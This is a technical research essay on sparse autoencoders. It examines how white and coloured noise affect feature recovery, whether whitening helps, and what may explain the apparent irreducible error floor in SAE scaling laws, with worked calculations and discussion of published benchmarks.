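Noise also affects features that do have a latent. For a feature with a random direction, it makes little difference whether the noise is white or concentrated, because the noise variance along a random direction averages 80/768 ≈ 0.10 in both cases. This adds little to the interference from other features, raising the standard deviation from about 0.93 to 0.99.

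The noise still has a noticeable effect on weak firings. Suppose the interference is Gaussian, and a detector projects each activation onto the feature's direction and applies the best threshold. The noise lowers the best F1 from 0.88 to 0.84 for the rare feature with strength 4.5, and from 0.65 to 0.59 for an equally rare feature with strength 3.5.

For a feature that lies entirely within the ten noisy directions, the noise has a standard deviation of 2.8, and the best F1 at strength 4.5 is only about 0.06. For most features with random directions, an encoder could ignore the noisy subspace and lose almost none of the signal, because on average only 10/768 ≈ 1.3% of such a feature's squared length lies there. An encoder can't avoid white noise this way, because white noise is equally strong in every direction.

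How coloured noise affects recovery therefore depends on its alignment with the features as well as its spectrum. A generator with random feature directions and an unrelated noise subspace would mostly test whether the autoencoder uses latents to fit noise instead of rare features. Testing whether noise hides features would require placing some features inside the noisy subspace.

### Superposition noise in SynthSAEBench

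Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the interference between features without adding noise by changing the number of dimensions between 256 and 1,536, since features overlap more in fewer dimensions. They kept the 16,384 features and trained every SAE with an L0 of 25. At the standard 768 dimensions, a feature's highest cosine similarity with any other feature is 0.15. If this scales with one over the square root of the dimension, as it does for random directions, it rises to about 0.26 at 256 dimensions and falls to 0.11 at 1,536. The interference is typically about 1.6 at 256 dimensions and 0.7 at 1,536, compared with feature strengths of 4 to 5.

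Explained variance fell as interference grew for every design except the Matching Pursuit SAEs, which used the overlaps to improve their fit, lowering their MCC and F1. A calculation with random directions suggests how. The best 25 of 4,096 random directions capture about 13% of the energy of an unrelated vector in 1,536 dimensions, and about 26% in 768 dimensions. With fewer dimensions, the wrong latents can therefore fit more of the unexplained remainder. Matching Pursuit SAEs can use this directly because they choose each latent to fit what the previous ones left unexplained. Ordinary SAEs choose all their latents from a single linear readout of the activation, which interference makes less accurate.

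Matching Pursuit SAEs also had the best explained variance in the standard benchmark, while Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1. This pattern broadly held when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the correlations between features, the firing rates, the spread of firing strengths and the depth of the hierarchy. A thorough search can thus fit even interference that is spread over many directions. This qualifies the earlier conclusion that white noise takes up few latents, which relied on the assumption that the SAE uses its slots for true features first.

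The test in which a greater spread of feature strengths raised MCC and lowered F1 used standard deviations from 0.5 to 10, the largest being more than twice the mean strength. At high spread, explained variance also dropped, and the oldest design, the standard SAE with an L1 penalty, had the best MCC.

The test itself causes some of the fall in F1. When firing strengths are drawn with a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 10, the generator's ReLU sets about a third of them to zero. The benchmark, as the paper describes it, still counts these as firings. Even a perfect detector would then miss about a third of all firings, which limits F1 to about 0.8.

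### Rare features add little to explained variance

SAEs can miss most rare features even without competition from noise. When Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on features with unequal frequencies, the recovered features were almost entirely the most frequent ones. Explained variance was about 71% whether an SAE recovered 7% or 43% of the true features.

How often each feature fires helps explain why the scores differ so much. Korznikov and colleagues drew each feature's firing probability log-uniformly between about 0.000003 and 0.063, so half the features fire less than once in 2,200 samples. A feature's strength does not depend on its frequency, so its share of the energy is roughly its share of the firings. The most frequent 8% of features account for about 55% of the firings, and the most frequent 43% for nearly 99%. If TopK found exactly the most frequent features, the ones it missed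 held only about 1.4% of the energy.

White noise with 1.4% of the energy would therefore have as much variance as all the features that TopK missed. An SAE could find or lose most of the true features without changing its explained variance by more than a researcher might attribute to noise. When researchers add noise to a test, they should report recovery separately for common and rare features, because an average over latents could hide the loss of the rare ones.

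### Has anyone compared white and coloured noise?

The closest experiment comes from older work on sparse coding. Chalk, Marre and Tkacik (2016), in *Relevant sparse codes with variational information bottleneck*, trained a sparse code on artificial 9 × 9 pixel images, each made of three bars with random positions and orientations. They first added white Gaussian noise, and the code recovered the bars. They then used noise with spatial correlations that extended 3 pixels vertically and 1 pixel horizontally.

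The individual learned features looked much the same as before, but few were oriented close to vertical. The code could not reconstruct even a noise-free vertical bar. Coloured noise had thus determined which features were missing from the code.

An SAE may respond in the opposite way. Chalk and colleagues trained their code to reconstruct the clean image from the noisy one, so representing the noise did not help. An SAE has to reconstruct its own noisy input, so it reduces its loss by representing strong noise. Vertical features could be recovered less well in both cases, but the SAE would probably learn vertical patterns that mix signal and noise instead of avoiding them. The paper does not state that the two kinds of noise had the same total variance.

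Autoencoder theory gives the same reason to care about the direction of noise. In *On Optimality Conditions for Auto-Encoder Signal Recovery*, Arpit, Zhou and colleagues (2016) derived limits on how accurately an encoder recovers feature strengths when it knows the true dictionary. Noise enters these limits only through its projection onto the feature directions, so noise at right angles to every feature does not affect recovery. When there are more features than dimensions, the features normally span the whole space and no such noise exists, but noise in some directions can still matter far more than noise in others. In their experiments, recovery was fairly robust to independent Gaussian noise added to each of 180 dimensions, but this did not test the effect of direction.

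A direct comparison for SAEs would be cheap. SynthSAEBench-16k could supply the same clean activations for every condition, with a fresh noise vector added to each. The total noise variance would stay at 80, and only its shape would change:

- no noise
- white noise
- noise with the covariance of the clean activations
- noise in ten random directions
- noise in 77 random directions
- noise in ten directions that contain some of the planted features

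Training three designs at three L0 values with five random seeds would take 270 runs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report that training one SAE takes 15–20 minutes on a single H100 processor, so all the runs would take about 80 hours.

The comparison should include MCC and F1 for each range of feature frequencies, the number of latents that point mainly into the noise subspace, and explained variance against both the clean signal and the noisy activation. If the calculation above is right, noise in ten random directions should remove rare features from the dictionary, while white noise should leave most of them in place with lower F1. If the same features are missing under both conditions, competition for latents is not the main effect.

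### Whitening when the noise covariance is known

Whitening is a linear transformation that makes a covariance matrix equal to the identity. If the covariance of the noise, Σₙ, is known, the transformation

y = Σₙ^(−1/2) x

turns coloured noise into white noise. Ordinary squared error on y is then the same as the weighted error that maximum likelihood requires for coloured Gaussian noise, so an SAE can train on y in the usual way.

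Suppose the noise has a variance of 8 in ten directions and 0.1 in the other 758. Whitening shrinks the ten directions by a factor of √80 ≈ 9 relative to the rest, so a latent that fits noise in those directions no longer removes more error than one that fits noise elsewhere. A feature in a random direction hardly changes. A feature entirely within the ten directions shrinks as much as the noise does, so whitening does not make it easier to detect.

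### Whitening when only the data are known

For real activations, the noise covariance Σₙ is unknown, so researchers can only whiten the data using the combined covariance of signal and noise. This can still work if the signal has about the same variance in every direction. For example, if the signal has a variance of 1 in every direction and noise raises the total to 9 in each of ten directions, whitening reduces the variance in those ten directions to 1 and lowers the noise's share of the total variance across all directions from about 9% to 1%.

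Arpit and colleagues prove that the signal is close to this ideal, with nearly the same variance in all directions, if the features are uncorrelated, have equal variances and overlap as little as possible. They present this as a justification for whitening. The result may not carry over to language models, because real features are correlated and common features have very different variances from rare ones.

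If the signal's variance differs across directions, whitening amplifies noise in the weak ones. In the earlier four-dimensional example, the signal variances were 9, 4, 1 and 0, and the white noise had a variance of 1 in each direction. Whitening scales each direction's total variance to 1, which leaves noise variances of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1. The noise's share of the total variance across all four directions rises from 22% to 45%. In general, its share after whitening equals the R² of a linear prediction of the white noise from the activation. For the signal whose variance fell as 1/i, whitening would raise the white noise from 25% of the variance to about 53%.

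The data covariance alone cannot show how much of the variance in each direction is noise. *Covariance Eigenvector Sparsity for Compression and Denoising* (2012) explains that white noise leaves the principal directions of a signal unchanged, while coloured noise generally moves them. The paper's method works better with coloured noise because it assumes that each principal direction involves only a few coordinates. Separating coloured noise from signal in language models would also need some extra assumption. The SAE error cannot simply be used as an estimate of the noise, because it includes features the SAE missed.

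### Whitening in practice

Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, compared SAEs with and without whitening on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. Whitening lowered explained variance from 0.81 to 0.77 for ReLU SAEs and from 0.84 to 0.79 for TopK SAEs. It raised the accuracy of classifiers that use a single latent from about 0.76 to 0.81 for both designs. Sarawatula and Klindt suggest that because whitening treats all directions as equally important, it may lead the SAE to use capacity on noisy ones.

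That explanation fits the calculation above but not their description of training, in which they reverse the whitening before computing the reconstruction loss. The loss therefore weights directions as it would without whitening, and whitening changes only the starting point, the course of training and the sparsity penalty. They also report much larger gains for ReLU SAEs, of 54% and 372%, on two tests that switch off selected latents. These gains deserve less weight because Chanin found that scores on both tests can get worse as an SAE trains.

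Delisle and Tan measured how whitening affects reconstruction in TopK SAEs with 64 active latents. The figures below compare standard training with training on whitened activations. In the whitened case, they reversed the whitening before measuring reconstruction.

| Model | Total FVU | FVU outside PC1 | Language model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.43% → 0.49% | 13.7% → 13.4% | 4.114 → 4.136 |
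| Pythia-1.4B | 0.91% → 0.95% | 22.1% → 21.8% | 3.196 → 3.202 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.04% → 0.10% | 32.3% → 19.6% | 2.505 → 2.465 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 4.4% → 4.9% | 19.8% → 20.0% | 3.042 → 3.041 |

Only Qwen improved much, and equalising most directions probably contributed little to its improvement. To avoid amplifying very weak directions, Delisle and Tan added a constant of 0.01% of PC1's variance to every variance before whitening. In Qwen, PC1 is so dominant that this constant is nearly 300 times the average variance of the other directions. The transformation therefore shrank PC1 about a hundredfold relative to most other directions and left the sizes of those directions almost unchanged relative to one another. Training without PC1 gave a similar FVU outside PC1, 20.2%.

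In Gemma, the constant is smaller than the average variance outside PC1, so the transformation came closer to full whitening, and it slightly increased the error outside PC1. Reducing variance in a few dominant directions thus seems safer than equalising it across all directions when nobody knows which weak directions contain noise. None of these experiments had known true features, so they cannot show whether whitening recovers more of them.

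The one recovery test in this work is a simulation by Sarawatula and Klindt with two features in two dimensions and no noise. The sparsest dictionary was not the true one before whitening, but after whitening the sparsest dictionaries were also the most accurate. With two features in two dimensions there is no superposition, and there is no noise for whitening to amplify, so the simulation shows the benefit of whitening when its main risk is absent.

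## How does the noise model change estimates of irreducible error?

White noise in the activations would make part of an SAE's error look irreducible, because adding latents removes white noise extremely slowly. The same amount of noise concentrated in a few directions would look like error that a larger dictionary can remove. But a floor, an error level at which the fitted curve flattens out, is poor evidence of white noise, because curved features, mistakes by the SAE and short training can all produce one too.

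### The scaling law for GPT-4

The best-known estimate of irreducible error comes from Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. They trained TopK SAEs on activations from a late layer of GPT-4, five sixths of the way through the model. They scaled every activation to length 1 and divided the squared error by the error of always predicting the average activation, so their measure is the FVU of the scaled activations. For an SAE with n latents, k of them active, they fitted

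L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k · ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The first term is the reducible error. At a fixed k it is a power law, proportional to n^(−a) with a = 0.017 + 0.042 ln k, so it shrinks towards zero as the SAE gets wider, and faster when more latents are active. The second term is the floor, which does not depend on n, so widening the SAE cannot lower it, although raising k can. The table gives the formula's values at 2²⁴ latents (about 16.8 million).

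| Active latents, k | Exponent a | Reducible error | Floor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 128 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.23 |

At k = 32, two thirds of the error would be irreducible. These predictions are for fully trained SAEs, and Gao and colleagues lacked the computing power to train their largest SAE, which is about this wide, for as long as the law assumes.

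Nobody can check the irreducible error by training an SAE that comes close to it, because the SAE would need too many latents. At k = 32, halving the reducible error takes about 71 times as many latents, and reducing it from 0.10 to 0.01 would take 24 trillion latents.

Gao and colleagues added the floor because the formula fitted much better with it, but they had not expected one. An SAE of unlimited width could reconstruct every activation perfectly with a single active latent, because it could have a latent for every possible direction. "Irreducible" therefore describes a curve fitted to SAEs of limited width and does not mean the error would remain in an infinitely wide one.

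### SAEs trained on pure noise

Gao and colleagues suggest that activations are a mixture of components with more or less structure, and that error on the less structured ones falls more slowly as SAE width increases. The extreme case would be Gaussian noise, which has no structure. To see how slowly error falls there, they trained SAEs of different widths on random 768-dimensional Gaussian vectors, using k = 32.

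The error on noise fell as n^(−0.04), where n is the number of latents, compared with about n^(−0.26) for activations from GPT-2 small, which have a similar number of dimensions. At these rates, 64 times as many latents would reduce the error by 15% on noise and by 66% on GPT-2's activations.

The experiment makes noise a plausible cause of the floor, but its data was pure noise, so it does not test whether sparse features plus a realistic amount of noise would produce the floor found for GPT-4. Gao and colleagues present this explanation as a hypothesis and write that they do not fully understand the floor.

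### Why white noise is so hard to fit

A simple calculation explains the slow fall. It is a leading-order illustration, which keeps only the largest term and ignores smaller corrections.

Suppose an SAE has n random directions in d dimensions, and r is the noise it has yet to reconstruct. The projection of r onto any one direction has variance ‖r‖²/d. The largest of n such projections is at most about ‖r‖ · √(2 ln n / d), so subtracting it removes at most about 2 ln(n)/d of the remaining energy. After k steps, the share left is

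(1 − 2 ln(n)/d)^k ≈ n^(−2k/d)

With 32 steps, this gives:

| Dimensions | Left with 16,384 latents | Left with 1,048,576 latents | Exponent 2k/d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.083 |
| 12,288 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.005 |

Information theory leads to the same formula. *Lossy Compression via Sparse Regression Codes* (2026) states that the lowest possible error for Gaussian data with variance σ² is σ²e^(−2R), where R is the information per coordinate in nats. Choosing one of n directions k times gives R = k ln(n)/d. Venkataramanan, Sarkar and Tatikonda (2012) proved in *Lossy Compression via Sparse Linear Regression* that choosing random directions one after another can reach this limit for very long vectors. At practical lengths, such greedy methods have errors well above this limit, according to *Lossy Compression via Sparse Regression Codes*.

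A real SAE would also capture less noise than the formula allows. The formula assumes new directions at every step, but an SAE reuses one dictionary, and a TopK SAE also picks all its latents at once. If it picks the 32 largest projections in 768 dimensions, about 70% of the noise is left with 16,384 latents and 57% with a million. That corresponds to an exponent of about 0.05, close to the 0.04 that Gao and colleagues measured.

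Suppose white noise makes up 20% of the variance of activations with 12,288 dimensions, the size used in GPT-3. Even if all 32 active latents were used to reconstruct the noise, its contribution to the error would fall only from 0.190 to 0.186 as the autoencoder grew from 16,384 to a million latents. If the latents reconstructed features instead, it would fall even less. Anyone fitting a curve to these errors would estimate an irreducible error near 0.19 or 0.20.

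By the same formula, the contribution could fall from 0.088 to 0.062 in 768 dimensions. Small generators therefore make white noise look easier to fit than it would be in a large model. White noise would be as hard to fit in 768 dimensions as in 12,288 only if the SAE were limited to two active latents instead of 32.

Gao and colleagues found that larger models in the GPT-4 family need wider SAEs to reach the same error at k = 32, and that the SAEs' error falls more slowly with width. Either white noise in more dimensions or a larger number of features would have this effect.

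The reducible part of the GPT-4 error does not behave like white noise. For white noise, the exponent 2k/d is proportional to k, so it would be four times as large at k = 128 as at k = 32. The fitted exponent rises only from 0.16 to 0.22.

### Noise in a few directions looks reducible

By contrast, if an SAE uses one active latent for the ten-direction noise of the previous section, the remaining noise falls with an exponent of about 0.22 as the number of latents grows from 100 to 1,000. This is between the exponents of 0.16 for GPT-4 at k = 32 and 0.26 for GPT-2 small.

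A researcher who fitted the scaling law to such data would therefore count the noise as reducible error. Even if two generators added the same noise energy, the fitted floor could contain nearly all of one's noise and almost none of the other's. Noise whose variance falls gradually across directions would be partly reducible, because the SAE could learn the strongest directions and leave the rest.

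Reducing this error is not necessarily progress, because the latents that fit the noise are not available for features. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) analyses a similar competition for latents in a model without noise. It treats training as dividing N latents among features, where the i-th most frequent feature has frequency proportional to i^(−(1+α)). If each feature needs one latent, the error falls as N^(−α).

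Some features may be manifolds (curves or surfaces) instead of single directions. The days of the week, for example, could form a circle. Extra latents can keep improving the reconstruction of a manifold by dividing it into smaller pieces. With n latents assigned to the manifold, its error falls as n^(−β). If β is smaller than α, the total error falls as N^(−β) and the common manifolds take up most of the latents. In one simulation with a single manifold, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

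Noise in ten directions would act like a manifold present on every input, with β of about 0.22. If α were 0.5, as in the simulation, the number of features found would grow as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), or about N^0.81. An SAE with 64 times as many latents would find only about 29 times as many features, even though its error kept falling along a smooth power law. Michaud and colleagues do not know α or β for real models, so they leave open whether real SAEs lose many latents in this way.

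### Nonlinear error as the floor

Engels and colleagues started their study of SAE error from the floor that Gao and colleagues had found. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, nonlinear error stays near 12% of the variance as SAEs get wider. They fitted a horizontal line to this nonlinear error and a power law plus a floor to the total error. The fitted floor was higher than the line, which implies that some linear error would also remain at any width.

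In their account, the floor consists of the dense component, which could include white noise, and the SAE's mistakes. Neither changes much with width. The SAE's mistakes alone could therefore produce a floor in data without noise. The slight fall in nonlinear error at other layers is uncertain because there are few SAEs to judge by.

The height of such a floor is very sensitive to small errors. The fitted curve for total error passes through about 0.31, 0.25 and 0.21 at 16,384, 131,072 and 1,048,576 latents. A power law plus a floor that fits these three rounded values exactly has a floor of 0.13. If the first and last values were 0.005 higher and the middle one 0.005 lower, the floor would be 0.19. With the opposite changes, the curve would be a straight line in ln n, with no floor. Gemma Scope has seven widths at this layer, so the real fit is better constrained than this three-point example,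 but all seven lie in the same 64-fold range.

### Curvature as the floor

Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, propose that the floor comes from the shape of the data. They model the activations as lying on a curved surface. A few active latents can only combine into a flat piece, and the surface bends away from it by an amount that grows with the curvature and with the square of the distance. The surface's intrinsic dimension, which is the number of independent directions in which a point can move while staying on the surface, is also relevant.

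Zaher and colleagues evaluated 844 Gemma Scope SAEs, covering all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Most layers have SAEs of only two widths. At a fixed L0, a power law with a floor has three unknowns (its scale, its exponent and the floor), so two widths cannot determine it. They therefore fitted floors at only six layers, three in each model.

Even there, few widths are available. Layer 20 of the 9B model has seven, but layers 9 and 31 have three each. A curve with three unknowns can usually pass through all three points, so the fit is no test of whether a floor belongs in the formula. Zaher and colleagues fitted up to nine L0 values together, which constrains the curve somewhat, but those fits share the same few widths.

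They also removed 19 of 212 data points that did not fit the assumed form of the law, including nine where a wider SAE had a larger error. Most of the removed points came from the two largest widths, which matter most for estimating a floor. This left each curve with data from about four widths on average.

Short training may also have raised the floors. Google trained the 16,384-latent SAEs on 4 billion tokens and the million-latent ones on 16 billion. The million-latent SAEs would have needed about 60 billion to be equally well trained, according to the rule that Gao and colleagues found for GPT-4. Undertrained wide SAEs have more error than they would with enough training, which flattens the right end of the curve and makes the fitted floor too high.

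In both models, the layers with higher curvature and intrinsic dimension also had higher floors. Three layers can be ranked in six ways, so for any one of these measures, random rankings would match the order of the floors in both models about once in 36 times. Zaher and colleagues call the result suggestive. It would be weak evidence against the noise explanation, because white noise spreads points in every direction, which tends to raise the measured intrinsic dimension.

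Including a floor also greatly changes the estimated exponent. For the three layers of the 2B model at L0 = 50, the exponent ranges from 0.12 to 0.23 without a floor and from 0.38 to 0.40 with one. The same SAEs can therefore be read as showing that error falls at different speeds in different layers, or at nearly the same speed towards different floors.

Zaher and colleagues compared the law with three alternatives, using a criterion that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The version with a floor scored best at five of the six layers. One alternative, a sum of two power laws, has no floor. But error from white noise in 12,288 dimensions would fall roughly as n^(−0.005), which is nearly constant over a 64-fold range of widths. The constant would then score better because it has one parameter fewer, even if the sum of power laws were correct.

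### Curved surfaces without noise

Curvature and intrinsic dimension rise and fall together in real models, so Zaher and colleagues also built 150 artificial surfaces in which they varied the two independently. The surfaces were noiseless and had 4 to 16 intrinsic dimensions within a 128-dimensional space. Thirteen were completely flat. The researchers trained TopK SAEs with k = 32 at five widths, from 256 to 4,096 latents, using the same stopping rule throughout.

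The next table shows how much of the variation between surfaces each property explains (R²). It covers the 113 curved surfaces with at least seven intrinsic dimensions. On surfaces with fewer dimensions, 32 active latents can cover both the directions along the surface and those in which it bends.

| Outcome | Intrinsic dimension alone | Curvature alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast error falls with width | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
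| Error at 4,096 latents | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.76 |

The SAEs reconstructed the flat surfaces almost perfectly, with errors below 0.00002. This was an easy case, since 32 latents are enough to represent a flat 16-dimensional surface exactly. Still, the experiment is good evidence that curvature can cause lasting error even without noise. White noise can be treated as a flat surface with as many intrinsic dimensions as the space, so it should mainly make error fall more slowly, as it did in the experiment by Gao and colleagues.

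The experiment does not show that the remaining error is irreducible. Zaher and colleagues argue in an appendix that, when few latents are active, some error from curvature would remain even with infinitely many latents. This conflicts with Gao and colleagues' point, because an SAE with a latent pointing at every location on the surface would reconstruct every location exactly. In their conclusion, Zaher and colleagues claim only that extra width reduces this error slowly over the widths they could train.

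The simplest example is a circle of radius 1. With n evenly spaced latents and one of them active, the mean squared error is about (π/n)²/3, which is 5% at n = 8 and 0.05% at n = 80. The error approaches zero as n grows, even though the circle is curved everywhere. Covering a surface with 20 intrinsic dimensions in the same way, within the range of 15 to 26 estimated for the six Gemma layers, would reduce the error only as about n^(−0.1), so a tenfold reduction would take ten billion times as many latents. Over any practical range of widths, such a surface could look much like white noise.

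The shape of the manifold also matters. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial manifolds, the loss on some kept falling as the SAEs used thousands of latents. On others, where points also varied in their distance from the centre, the loss levelled off early. Their loss includes the sparsity penalty, so part of the remaining loss is the penalty on active latents rather than reconstruction error.

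### How the floor depends on width and L0

A fitted power law can have a convincing floor even when the true error has none. Suppose the error at 16,384 latents is 0.30, made up of two parts that both go to zero as the number of latents, n, grows. One part is 0.20 and falls as n^(−0.26), the exponent Gao and colleagues measured for GPT-2 small. The other is 0.10 and falls as n^(−0.04), the exponent they measured for Gaussian noise. The table shows the floor of a power law fitted exactly to the errors at three widths, each eight times the one before.

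| Range of widths | Fitted floor |
|---|---|
| 16,384 to 1 million | 0.064 |
| 1 million to 67 million | 0.053 |
| 67 million to 4.3 billion | 0.042 |

The estimated floor drops each time the range of SAE sizes used in the fit moves up. If fits to larger SAEs kept giving lower floors, that would suggest slowly falling error instead of a true limit, but it would not show whether the slowly falling part was noise or curvature.

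A floor also applies only to the L0 at which it was estimated. In the formula for GPT-4, the floor falls by about 11% between k = 32 and k = 128. In 12,288 dimensions, the 96 additional latents would absorb only about 0.8% of white noise by chance if they were all used for features. If they were all used to fit the noise, they could remove up to about 23% of it in an autoencoder with 2²⁴ latents. The 11% fall lies between these extremes, so it neither supports nor rules out white noise.

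When L0 is too low, the floor may include error from the mixed directions described in *Sparse but Wrong*. Widening the dictionary while L0 stays too low might not remove this error.

The formula also fails when L0 is high. It implies that halving the floor would take about 3,500 times as many active latents, or more than 110,000 when starting from 32. But reconstruction becomes trivial once there are about as many active latents as dimensions, so Gao and colleagues restrict the law to small k. In GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, the trends began to break down around k = 256. At k = 512, many latents were active on a large share of inputs, somewhat like principal components, and the error depended much less on width. A curve fitted there would be flatter because the SAEs had learned a different kind of solution, even if the activations were no noisier.
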